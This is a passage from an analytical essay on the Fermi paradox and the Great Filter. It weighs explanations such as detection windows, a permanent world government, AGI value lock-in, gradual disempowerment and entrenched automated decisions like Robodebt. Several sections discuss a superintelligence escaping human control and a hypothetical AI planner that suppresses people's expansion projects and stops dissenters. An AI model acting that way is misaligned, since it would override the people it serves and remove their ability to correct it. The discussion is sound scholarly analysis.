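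Waiting therefore gains nothing until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. Even then, it could trap some of the background radiation in insulated containers and use that as a new place to put disorder. More matter would allow more containers, so Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling universe is another reason to take control of as much of it as possible. They warn that their model leaves out some effects of cosmic expansion, which might invalidate both their argument and the one they criticise. Until someone works out those effects, aestivation gives an AI no clear reason to be quiet now.

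### Outgrowing the telescopes

A civilisation might also fall silent without deciding to, because its technology moves on to things we can't detect. Garrett, who earlier proposed that AI destroys civilisations within 200 years, has since developed this much more cheerful explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, and Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, replace the lifetime L in the Drake equation with a detection window, the time during which a civilisation produces signals that our instruments could pick up:

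τ<sub>d</sub> = (1/α) × ln(K<sub>max</sub>/K<sub>min</sub>)

Technology grows exponentially at rate α. It becomes detectable at level K<sub>min</sub>, and above K<sub>max</sub> it relies on methods unknown to us. Garrett assumes that K<sub>max</sub> is a million times K<sub>min</sub>, so the window between them lasts about 20 doubling times. The last column below uses Garrett's optimistic rate of one new civilisation per century.

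| Doubling time | What Garrett compares it to | Detection window | Civilisations detectable at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Pre-industrial growth | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | The late 20th century | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | The early AI era | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year or less | Growth driven by ASI | 20 years or less | 0.2 or fewer |

The two slower rates come from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was doubling. A wider range of detectable technology makes little difference, since a ratio of 10<sup>15</sup> would make every window only two and a half times as long.

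Garrett's main example is radio on Earth. From about 1930 to 1990, a small number of powerful transmitters broadcast in narrow bands. Since then, billions of weak devices that spread their signals across wide bands have replaced them, but most searches still target the older, narrow-band signals.

If civilisations are detectable for only 100 to 200 years, the number we could detect is the same as in Garrett's paper on AI as the Great Filter, but they may go on thriving for millions of years after they fall silent. Radio silence fits both accounts equally well, so it is not evidence that AI destroys civilisations.

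The new model is simple, and Garrett lists several things that would lengthen the window, including automatic beacons and civilisations that choose to stop advancing. Searches are also more likely to find civilisations that develop slowly. If one civilisation in a hundred has a window of 2,000 years and the other 99 have 20 years each, the slow one is detectable for slightly longer than the other 99 combined. Nobody can measure K, and the model rests on the unsupported assumption that technology eventually becomes invisible.

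A civilisation can give up radio more easily than it can give up using energy, and the energy it uses has to leave as heat. Garrett therefore recommends looking for waste heat and giant structures, which should last far longer than any one technology. Infrared surveys of other galaxies have so far found no clear case of such waste heat. A short detection window can explain why radio telescopes have found no signals, but not why no civilisation has filled its galaxy with machines.

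### Rational for what purpose?

Popov's argument depends on AI rejecting expansion as irrational, but a plan is rational only in relation to a goal. If people want to travel to other stars, an AI that serves them well would look for a cheap and safe way to get them there. An AI that prevents the trip is following some other goal, either its own or one its designers chose. Ivliev says rationality depends on goals, yet accepts that AI would suppress "irrational" prestige projects. These claims are consistent only if prestige is not one of the AI's goals.

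Different goals lead equally rational planners to very different policies:

| What the AI is trying to achieve | Likely policy |
|---|---|
| Comfort for people now alive | Stay at home, since no probe reaches another star in their lifetime |
| Survival of the civilisation | Send a few backups to nearby stars, if they reduce the total risk |
| Knowledge of life elsewhere | Visit every living planet, including Earth |
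| As much computation as possible | Take all the matter within reach |
| Prestige for its owners | Go, and make sure that others notice |

The orthogonality thesis, which Bailey uses to argue that AI is dangerous, implies that a very intelligent system could have any of these goals, so intelligence alone would not lead civilisations to adopt the same policy. Sandberg and colleagues admit that their own proposal has the same weakness, because one unusual civilisation, or one group within it, is enough to make the explanation fail.

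Popov's idea seems more plausible as a claim about the people who build the planners. Perhaps people everywhere want AI that improves their own lives, and so give it practical, short-term goals. Such an AI would reject building starships in every generation, and a civilisation could stay at home for a million years without ever having decided to. This is plausible for many civilisations, but it depends on what their members want, so it can't be assumed to apply to all of them, which was the attraction of the appeal to reason.

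This explanation also covers only the projects that the AI controls. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy in Ivliev's probe would cost about 1.25 million dollars. Even if the launch took a thousand times as much energy, that energy would cost 1.25 billion dollars, which some individuals could pay today, though the probe itself would cost more. A religious community, a rich enthusiast or a second AI with other goals could therefore launch a probe even if the main AI decided against it. To keep the whole civilisation at home, the main AI would need the power to stop them.

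## A permanent world government that prevents expansion

A world government could stop everyone on its planet from launching starships, including the rich enthusiasts and religious communities who might ignore an AI planner's advice. Robin Hanson now thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to fail. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias written a few years after the grabby aliens model, he guesses that a substantial part of the Great Filter still lies ahead, and that it is mainly the risk of a stable, restrictive world government.

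Hanson argues that people have long been talking, travelling and trading increasingly across borders, and that the world's cultures have been merging. Meanwhile, states have become more capable, more centralised and readier to intervene on moral grounds. If these trends continue, Hanson expects a relatively totalitarian world government, competent enough to suppress any dissent that might end it. A collapse of civilisation would only interrupt the process, because the next civilisation would probably follow the same path. The argument doesn't require AI, though Hanson expects the trends to continue if human-level AIs come to dominate society.

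Hanson's argument requires only that a world government form before the first interstellar colonists leave, and even a self-sufficient settlement on Mars may be centuries away. His argument could therefore be right even if world government is unlikely in the near future. According to an article from the Cato Institute, it is unlikely, and the war in Ukraine and the rise of nationalist movements in the United States and Europe have made it even less likely.

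### Four possible endings

Hanson sees four ways in which humanity's long-term future could turn out:

1. Relatively free colonists reach other stars, and soon the Galaxy contains so many different cultures that nobody can control them all.
2. A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
3. Colonists leave, but Earth's government constrains them so heavily and permanently that they can neither develop in their own way nor threaten Earth.
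4. A world government becomes entrenched and never lets colonists leave.

Hanson counts everything that leads to any of three outcomes as the future part of the filter: a final catastrophe, permanent control over colonists, or a government that lets nobody leave. A final catastrophe is hard to bring about because intelligence could evolve again, and Hanson thinks even a full-scale nuclear war today would not be enough. Controlling colonists forever seems "crazy hard" to him. He therefore gives the most weight to a government that prevents anyone from leaving.

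Controlled colonisation is odd to include because a Galaxy full of colonists under government control could be as easy to notice as one full of free colonists. It would help explain the silence only if the government also kept its colonies few or small.

Hanson came to this view gradually. An earlier post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, contrasts disasters caused by too little coordination, such as wars, with disasters caused by too much. A world government might suppress the technology needed for starships, or allow it but forbid anyone to use it for expansion. Hanson called a permanent ban "not a terribly likely scenario", but he also thought the death of all life on Earth was unlikely, and he was similarly worried about both.

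### Why a government would forbid people to leave

A government might fear that its colonists could travel beyond its reach, multiply, and become collectively more powerful than the system they came from. Hanson writes that Earth might soon have to contest control of itself with "arbitrarily-strange and powerful descendants". Such fears are reasonable because no signal or ship can travel faster than light. News of a rebellion at the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and the government's orders would arrive more than eight years after the rebellion began.

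The motive for preventing expansion could also be concern for welfare. A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that a civilisation might achieve enormous welfare without expanding, and would do better to lock that in than to risk a catastrophe. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that a world government might use just this sort of reasoning to prevent expansion.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) gives such a government a more specific reason to prevent expansion, arguing that some disasters could destroy even a civilisation spread across a galaxy. One is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a very high-energy experiment might create a bubble with different laws of physics, which would grow at the speed of light. Others include hostile self-copying spacecraft and contagious ideas that ruin any society that hears them.

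Settling more stars gives little protection against dangers of this kind and creates more places where they could start. In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries of this risk every century. If each system had only a one in a trillion chance per century of starting such a disaster, the Galaxy would have an even chance of surviving about 700 years.

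Stone considers several ways to police a galaxy. One is to limit the resources any civilisation may own and give a single enforcer enough power to stop anyone who exceeds the limit. That enforcer might become corrupt, change its values or set off the disaster itself. A less centralised option is to build monitors into every civilisation's machines. Another is to have the same AI run every settled star system, so that all of them behave predictably. Never expanding would be simpler than any of these. Stone doesn't consider it a serious option, because it would give up most of the universe's resources, but a more cautious government might disagree.

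Nobody knows whether these dangers exist. Stone's probability that they do, and that they could destroy a galactic civilisation, ranges from 20 to 70 percent "depending on the day". One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thought that most of them either allow some defence or depend on shaky physics. Another noted that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would eventually be out of reach of any shared disaster, so at least some of the civilisation would survive. A government that believed in the dangers could still ban expansion, even if they weren't real.

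Staying at home does not protect a civilisation from colonists or experiments from other planets, though. Stone suggests that the existence of aliens might strengthen the case for expanding quickly. A ban makes the most sense to a government that thinks its civilisation is alone. If every civilisation stayed at home, each would see an empty sky and might well conclude that it was alone.

### Why earlier dictatorships did not last

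A "singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. According to the post *Singleton*, a single world government would reduce the danger of nuclear war, respond to pandemics with one strategy and make workable rules for AI at least conceivable, but a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential disaster.

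*The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, examines how stable such a tyranny could be. Caplan had summarised the argument on Econlib (2005). The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or the world was merely lucky.

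Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can keep finding successors who believe in it. While freer countries exist, shielding its future leaders from outside influences makes the state fall dangerously behind its rivals, but exposing them may make them lose faith in the system. He therefore sees the main dangers as technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to fall behind.

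Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, as he recounts on Econlib (2008). He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes might bring about this one. He acknowledges that the figure is a guess. The estimate covers any such government that lasts at least a thousand years, but one that blocked expansion for as long as Earth can support advanced life would have to last 500,000 times as long.

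### What AI would add

AI could solve the problem of succession by making successors unnecessary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of a wide variety of values perfectly, far into the future. The paper also argues that it would be possible to build AGI-run institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

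The first of these claims is easier to check, because engineers already know how to protect data from decay. Suppose a government stores its values in ten billion bits, a little over a gigabyte, and each copy of each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a computer compares the copies and corrects any that disagree with the majority. Over half a billion years, about 15 million errors would go uncorrected with three copies and about 50 with five. With seven copies, the chance of a single error would be about one in 6,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the system would not protect against a rebel who could edit all seven at once. It also would not correct a flaw in the original.

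The government would have to preserve the interpreter of its constitution as well as the exact text, because people reinterpret old constitutions without changing a word. An AI is data, so the government could keep the original version and have it review the decisions of later versions, which human founders cannot do after they die.

AI would also make a government less dependent on people to enforce its rules. Every dictator has relied on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse an order or change sides. A secret police with one officer for every hundred people would need about 80 million officers to watch today's world population, and any of them could turn traitor. AI systems could read messages, follow movements and inspect factories for starship parts. The government would then need the loyalty only of the few people who control those systems, and perhaps not even theirs. Building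 a starship in secret would be particularly hard, because it takes a lot of energy and specialised industry.

Holden Karnofsky, among others, has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* on the blog Cold Takes, he lists this as one of the weakest parts of a larger argument and calls the main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", with no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go further, but they claim that such stability would be feasible, which is a much weaker claim than that it will happen, let alone on nearly every planet.

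A government can use AI in this way only if it can make the AI obey, and Garrett and Bailey expect civilisations to fail at that. Their explanation therefore applies to civilisations where a superintelligence takes over because nobody can control it, while this one applies to those where a person or group can control it and might rule forever. A superintelligence that escaped control would probably expand, according to Hanson's older argument about visible AIs, so it would not be part of the filter.

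If AGI can lock in almost any values, it can lock in a goal of settling the Galaxy just as well as a ban on doing so. A government with that goal locked in would send out ships for millions of years, and nobody at home could stop it.

AI weakens the main motive for a ban. Hanson's government fears that distant colonists will change into something strange, but if it can use AI to keep its own values fixed for half a billion years, it could send copies of that AI to other stars and expect them to keep the same values. That would make controlled colonisation far easier than Hanson supposes. The ban makes sense only if the AI is reliable enough to rule one planet forever but not reliable enough to govern colonies as well. A very cautious government might take that view, because a single faulty copy among billions could be enough to create a rival.

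### Lasting for half a billion years

A reader of Hanson's post objected that he applies a double standard. Hanson dismisses most catastrophes because Earth has half a billion years in which to produce another civilisation. By the same standard, a government that prevents expansion would have to stay in power for half a billion years, or at least leave nobody behind who could expand later. Another reader pointed out that ancient Egypt, probably the longest-lasting civilisation, survived only three or four thousand years.

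The table shows how low a government's annual risk of falling would have to be for it to have an even chance of lasting, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| How long the ban has to last | Yearly chance that the government falls |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years, as in Caplan's estimate | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 500 million years, Hanson's recent figure for Earth | 1 in 720 million |
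| 1.5 billion years, Hanson's earlier figure for Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion |

No human institution has come close to the figures in the lower rows. But the risk need not stay constant, since a government that learned from each crisis could become harder to overthrow. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every 50 years, nearly half of such governments would never fall. This is the most plausible route to permanence, but it requires the risk to keep falling towards zero rather than level off at a low value.

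Some of the remaining risk comes from space. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth perhaps once in a hundred million years, so over half a billion years the government would have to deflect about five. A competent government with space technology could probably do so, but it would have to keep powerful rockets working all that time while making sure nobody used them to leave.

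Internal splits may be harder to prevent. A commenter on Overcoming Bias predicted that factions would form inside a world government, that those at the top would use it to enrich themselves, and that the resulting stagnation would lead to revolt. Hanson partly agrees, saying in *Beware Competent World Govt* that existing forms of government don't seem able to manage a whole world and that a world government of that sort probably wouldn't last long. He worries more about futarchy, the better form he proposes, in which people choose goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy whose goal was to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. Hanson imagines it letting the population shrink comfortably to extinction.

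Even after the last human died, another species could evolve and expand into space. One reader doubted that any successor could industrialise once its predecessors had used up the easily mined oil and metal. Another described a slow route through water power, iron and aluminium, which are too abundant to run out. Half a billion years is also long enough for new coal to form. To prevent expansion after its people had died out, a government would need to leave machines that enforced the ban on any later species.

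The government's goals could also change. Hanson believes that cultures decay when they have no competitors, and a reader objected that this contradicts the idea of a world government whose culture stays the same for half a billion years. The reply, apparently Hanson's, was that a stable government might appear only after civilisation had risen and fallen many times. Hanson also suggests in his post that once technological innovation runs out, a government will no longer need to be flexible and will only have to maintain its powers. Neither point explains what would keep the government's goals from changing. An AI that enforces stored values could do so, which makes this version of the filter more convincing with AI than without it.

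### Whether one escape is enough

The many cycles of rise and fall give colonists more chances as well. A government that falls can be followed by another attempt, but colonists who have spread through the Galaxy can't be called back, as one of the replies to Hanson's readers points out. Suppose that in each cycle of civilisation there is a chance *a* that free colonists get away and a chance *b* that a permanent government takes hold first. If neither happens, civilisation falls and a new cycle begins. With enough cycles, the chance that colonists eventually get away is

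*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a permanent government is ten times as likely as an escape in each cycle, colonists still escape from about 9 percent of planets. With Garrett's optimistic figure of ten million civilisations in a billion years, colonists would escape from about 900,000 planets. For colonists to escape from only one, a permanent government would have to be about ten million times as likely as an escape.

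People can also try to leave while the government is in power. One serious attempt per century would mean five million attempts in half a billion years. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the government would have to keep each attempt's chance of success to about one in seven million or less. Fewer people might try if most were content to stay or if an AI had persuaded them that expansion was pointless, but the government would still have to stop everyone who did.

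Even a ship that left the planet might not escape. At 1 percent of the speed of light, it would take about 420 years to reach the nearest star. A government with probes that travel at 10 percent of the speed of light could discover the launch up to 370 years later and still have a probe reach the star first. The ship might avoid this by hiding its destination or by travelling too fast to be overtaken. A government that relied on pursuit would also have to build armed interstellar probes and trust them to return or switch themselves off.

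### A Galaxy full of governments

If permanent governments were the main reason for the silence, the Galaxy would contain many living civilisations. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century, and with each government lasting half a billion years, about five million would exist at any time. If they were spread evenly among the Galaxy's stars, the nearest would probably be about 100 light years away. This is possible, because radio searches could easily have missed a neighbour that doesn't broadcast. But such a neighbour would have had a very long time to notice the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere.

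A government that forbade its own people to leave because it feared rivals should also fear what might evolve on Earth. It could send a probe to watch humanity or prevent it from expanding. Hanson suggests that if any UFOs have been alien craft, their makers probably live under a government that blocks expansion. But sending probes to other planets requires the same abilities that the government was trying to prevent anyone from having. A government that never sends any can control its own colonists but not its neighbours', and all five million governments would have to accept that danger for half a billion years.

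## How automated governance could keep poor decisions in place

A society can get stuck with a bad policy that nobody meant to be permanent. Hanson's world government deliberately prevents expansion into space, but officials who hand decisions to software may only want quicker and cheaper rulings, and find years later that they can't change them. Entrenchment is the process by which a decision becomes harder to reverse the longer it stands. If AI strengthened this process enough, a civilisation might keep a fatal mistake, or a rule that happens to prevent expansion, long after the people who made it had died.

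### One decision, step by step

Suppose a tax agency lets software choose whom to audit. The agency and its figures are imaginary, but John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses tax enforcement as an example of work that suits software, because revenue agencies are short of staff and people are bad at spotting connections between large sets of financial records.

The agency wants everyone to pay what they owe, but it first needs an objective that software can measure, so it settles for the share of audits that uncover evasion. It estimates from a small pilot that 12 percent of shopkeepers and 8 percent of landlords evade tax, and the software therefore sends every auditor to the shopkeepers. The true figures are 10 percent for shopkeepers and 15 percent for landlords.

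The agency then judges the software by the results of these audits. They uncover evasion by 10 percent of shopkeepers, which is still more than the 8 percent estimated for landlords, so the software keeps selecting shopkeepers. More audits of shopkeepers will never correct the mistake, because they produce no data on landlords. Every record is accurate, and the agency writes in its annual report that the policy works roughly as expected.

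Meanwhile, the auditors who used to pick cases by judgement retire, and the agency sees no reason to train replacements. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, calls this kind of loss "capability debt". The savings appear at once, but nobody notices the missing skills until something goes wrong. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that institutions will come to resist human decisions altogether, and compares humanity's position to a conservatorship, in which a court puts someone else in charge of a person's affairs. People under a conservatorship get little chance to practise making decisions or to prove that they still can.

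Finally, other systems come to depend on the audits. Banks use the results to set interest rates for shopkeepers, and the finance ministry builds its forecasts on them. An official who suspects that landlords are the bigger problem has to justify disrupting these systems, with no recent data on landlords and no experienced auditors to collect any. This gets harder the longer the policy lasts, because more systems rely on it and fewer people remember how to work without it.

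### Danaher on rule by algorithm

Danaher calls a system an "algocracy" if algorithms collect and organise the information behind its decisions, and so limit what the people in it can do. He uses the word neutrally, without implying that machines have seized power. People may still be "in the loop", where nothing happens without their command, or "on the loop", where the software acts alone but they can override it. Neither arrangement helps much if people can't understand what they are supposed to check.

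Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, the property that gives a public authority the right to be obeyed. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and reliance on algorithms limits both. Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses in which software assigns each item to any free shelf space. The workers know that this saves room, but very different products sit side by side, and nobody can find anything without directions from the software. Danaher fears that public decisions will also come to depend on systems people cannot follow, even if the first ones are easy to understand.

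An obvious reply is that governments should use only software that people can understand. Danaher sees three obstacles:

- Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret.
- Machine-learning systems form their own rules from data, and often nobody can say exactly why they produce a given result.
- Programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones, so a decision may depend on how dozens of them interact.

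The third obstacle is the most relevant to entrenchment because it grows with time. Danaher also warns that human review is hard to introduce once opaque systems dominate a field. Even where review is possible, most citizens would have to trust the experts who did it. He considers giving everyone a personal AI to explain the other systems, but doubts that this would keep people in control. In the human–computer chess teams of the time, top players could be at a disadvantage because they overruled the computer too readily.

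Legitimacy is a separate problem from error, though, because an opaque system might have no right to rule and still choose better policies than an elected government. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* also disputes Danaher's conclusion, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of particular rights and duties, and that these may not apply to software in the same way. Whether or not an opaque system is legitimate, its relevance to the Great Filter depends on whether people can find and reverse its mistakes.

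Officials catch some mistakes before a policy takes effect. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that bureaucrats who raise objections and judges who block orders protect a democracy from hasty or tyrannical decisions. Replacing these officials and judges with perfectly obedient software would remove that protection, because the software would carry out a mistaken order as readily as a good one.

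### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from single agencies to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and a company depends on its workers. If machines do all these jobs better, a state can prosper while its citizens don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the predicted result as a slow drift, irreversible in practice, towards an efficient state that AI runs and citizens can't influence. This drift doesn't require an AI to rebel or an official to seek permanent power.

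People who lose their leverage over a government also lose an important way of correcting its mistakes. People who suffer under a bad policy can strike, resign or refuse to pay, and a government that needs them has to respond. If machines do their work, the government can ignore them more safely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence over a civilisation's direction with no realistic way of ever regaining it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the objectives and the rules, so delegation alone does not meet this definition.

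Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that people would lose the power to correct automated governance. Governments already favour visible crises over slow-building risks, and AI that ranks problems by how much attention they attract would make this worse. Each emergency takes money and analysts away from the offices that plan ahead. Once those offices have lost too much expertise, rebuilding them means competing for funds with AI systems that already seem to do the job. By then nobody can challenge the values that programmers wrote into the software decades earlier, even if most people have come to reject them.

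In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if the government adds safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. Sahoo chose the equations behind these figures to represent the argument, so the figures are not evidence of how quickly a real government would decline. As a remedy, Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency. Governments would keep prevention budgets that can't be diverted to crises, and would require people to debate some decisions themselves even though AI would be faster.

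### Replies to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson gives the fullest reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a forum post he describes as very rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either need AI to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people want, or end with a few people holding all the power. If machines took every job, people would earn no wages, but some would still own the machines. If AIs earned money too, governments could tax it at more than half and give the proceeds to people. The leaders of powerful states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

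Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond, with AI's help. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, he argues, so refusing to let well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake.

In a comment under *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors argued that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone acts sensibly but all end up worse off. Suppose several neighbouring states are in an arms race and each has an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also race to make binding threats first, or the weaker states might reject a complicated treaty for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless. The commenter was unsure, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier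 or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, replies more simply that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Sahoo also expects elections to continue, but with representatives approving recommendations that no human can assess. Formal power can outlast real power. British officials, for example, still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in them. But British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so they are a poor precedent for a gradual loss of power that nobody resists.

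In the scenarios of Kulveit and others, feedback only ever makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička mainly criticises this lack of opposition, and expects people to organise against AI, for it and against each other, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. A mass movement can reverse a policy, good or bad, even when the official procedures for doing so have stopped working.

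The forum post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the theory's assumption that today's institutions respond to people well enough to correct their course. If public understanding has already deteriorated, a society might not recognise the problem in time, which weakens Davidson's hope that it could respond as the problem develops. This earlier deterioration would also mean that AI was not the only cause.

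### How automation could improve correction

Software's mistakes should be easier to correct than an official's. An agency can run a program on thousands of past cases and compare its decisions with what happened. It can also submit the same case twice, changing only the applicant's name, to see whether the decision changes. When the agency finds a fault, one update can remove it from every office on the same day, whereas retraining ten thousand officials takes years and some will carry on as before.

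The imaginary tax agency could also have avoided its mistake by sending only 50 of every 1,000 audits to landlords. On average, it would have caught about 38 evaders in five years, instead of the 20 that its pilot implied. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Human auditors might resent visiting people they believed to be honest, but software would still select them.

Danaher accepts much of this case. When he wrote, algorithms already made better predictions than human experts in some fields, and he takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting human discretion could protect minorities from unconscious bias. Designers can build their biases into software, but they can also look for and reduce them.

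Human institutions already entrench mistakes without automated governance. Julius Caesar's calendar made the year about 11 minutes too long. Scholars were complaining about it by the thirteenth century, but Pope Gregory XIII didn't correct it until 1582. Britain adopted the correction in 1752 and Russia in 1918. Programmers later created a similar problem by storing years as two digits to save memory. By the 1990s, so many systems relied on this that governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars changing them before the year 2000. In both cases, dependence on a flawed system made a known mistake hard to correct, but people eventually corrected it.

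When an agency updates a program that every office uses, any new mistake reaches all of them at once. Human officials make slightly different mistakes from one another, and comparing their results can reveal which methods work. An agency that runs the same program everywhere can't make that comparison unless it deliberately keeps some variety in its methods.

Forecasting markets could reward people for finding mistakes. Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias that better ways of governing might correct harmful cultural change and let free colonists reach the stars sooner. Under futarchy, the system he favours, traders could bet on how much tax the agency would collect if it began auditing landlords, and separately on how much it would collect if it didn't. The market would cancel the bets on whichever option the agency rejected. An accountant who knew that landlords were cheating could profit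 by trading, and the agency would see the evidence in the prices even if its managers had ignored the accountant's letters.

A prediction market works best when the result is known within a few years, because few traders would tie up their money in a bet on the next thousand years. It also can't correct the objective it is given. If the objective is tax revenue, traders earn money by predicting revenue and have no reason to point out that the tax is unfair.

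### A two-state model

Software might make fewer mistakes than officials do and yet leave society worse off, if the mistakes it makes last much longer. A simple model illustrates this, with figures chosen for the purpose and not taken from any real government. At any time, a policy is either good or bad. Good policies turn bad at a rate of *e* per year, and people replace bad ones with good ones at a rate of *r* per year. In the long run, changes in the two directions balance, and the share of time under a bad policy is

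*e* / (*e* + *r*)

| Arrangement | Error rate *e* | Reversal rate *r* | Average life of a mistake | Share of time under a bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 50% |
| Software, with much slower correction | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 91% |
| Software, with correction unchanged | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 years | 9% |
| Software, with faster correction | 0.01 | 1 | 1 year | 1% |

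The share depends only on the ratio of the error rate *e* to the correction rate *r*. If software makes a tenth as many mistakes as people do, society does better overall as long as correction is less than ten times slower.

The damage from slow correction also takes a long time to appear. Suppose that every arrangement starts with a good policy. After ten years, the chance that a bad policy is in force is 43 percent under human officials and 9 percent under software that corrects mistakes much more slowly. The software remains less likely to have a bad policy in force for about 70 years. If it corrected mistakes as quickly as the officials do, its chance after ten years would be 6 percent, so a ten-year trial could hardly distinguish software whose mistakes last a decade from software whose mistakes last a millennium.

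The model keeps *r* constant, but entrenchment makes reversal less likely as a policy ages, so some mistakes might last forever. Automation could also make reversal more likely as a policy ages, if records accumulate and make old mistakes easier to spot.

### From a bad policy to a filter

Entrenchment can act as a filter only if the mistake is fatal or blocks expansion, outlasts every reform, and recurs in nearly all civilisations. Persistent errors in choosing which taxpayers to audit, for example, need not prevent a civilisation from settling the Galaxy.

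Slow correction is most dangerous when a mistake takes generations to become fatal. Suppose a policy would destroy a civilisation after 100 years in force, perhaps by poisoning the soil in a way the software doesn't measure. At the human officials' reversal rate of 0.1, only about one such mistake in 22,000 would last that long. At a rate of 0.001, about 90 percent would. But people usually notice when a policy begins to kill them, and the worse the damage, the stronger their reason to override the software. The mistake would be fatal only if the harm became obvious too late or if people could no longer intervene.

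A rule could also block expansion without anyone intending a ban. A launch regulator might program its software to refuse any flight whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit. Nobody has flown a starship, so the software has little data and gives a high estimate. It then refuses every starship, so it never gets more data. This repeats the tax agency's mistake. But unlike a deliberate ban, the rule has no committed defenders, and would-be colonists could campaign for an exception or launch without permission. If the software stopped all of them for half a billion years, it would amount to the permanent government that Hanson fears.

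The loss of human skill makes a poor rule less likely to last that long. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns of a society that no longer knows how to sustain what it depends on. If nobody can repair the software that enforces a rule, it will eventually fail, and the rule will lapse. The failure might be disastrous, but any survivors would be free to try again.

Software that could repair itself would avoid this problem. But to run an industrial society for millions of years, it would have to be very capable, so it would probably correct its factual mistakes, because they would interfere with its objective. It would not have the same reason to correct the objective itself, so the mistakes most likely to last are mistaken objectives. These should vary between civilisations, and most would neither destroy a civilisation nor stop it from expanding into space.

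## Evidence on automated decisions and their correction

Governments have automated decisions for long enough to make serious mistakes and correct some of them. Inquiries and court cases in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have established roughly how long the corrections took and who brought them about. In all three places, an agency wrongly accused people of owing it money. The agencies used arithmetic, fixed rules or risk scores, which are far simpler than the advanced AI that most writers on the Great Filter have in mind.

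### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved, describes how it worked:

1. The software took a person's income for a whole year from tax records.
2. It divided this by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
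3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they couldn't, the department demanded repayment.

This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the software would count 1,000 dollars of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person might need payslips from years earlier to disprove this, because the scheme went back to 2010.

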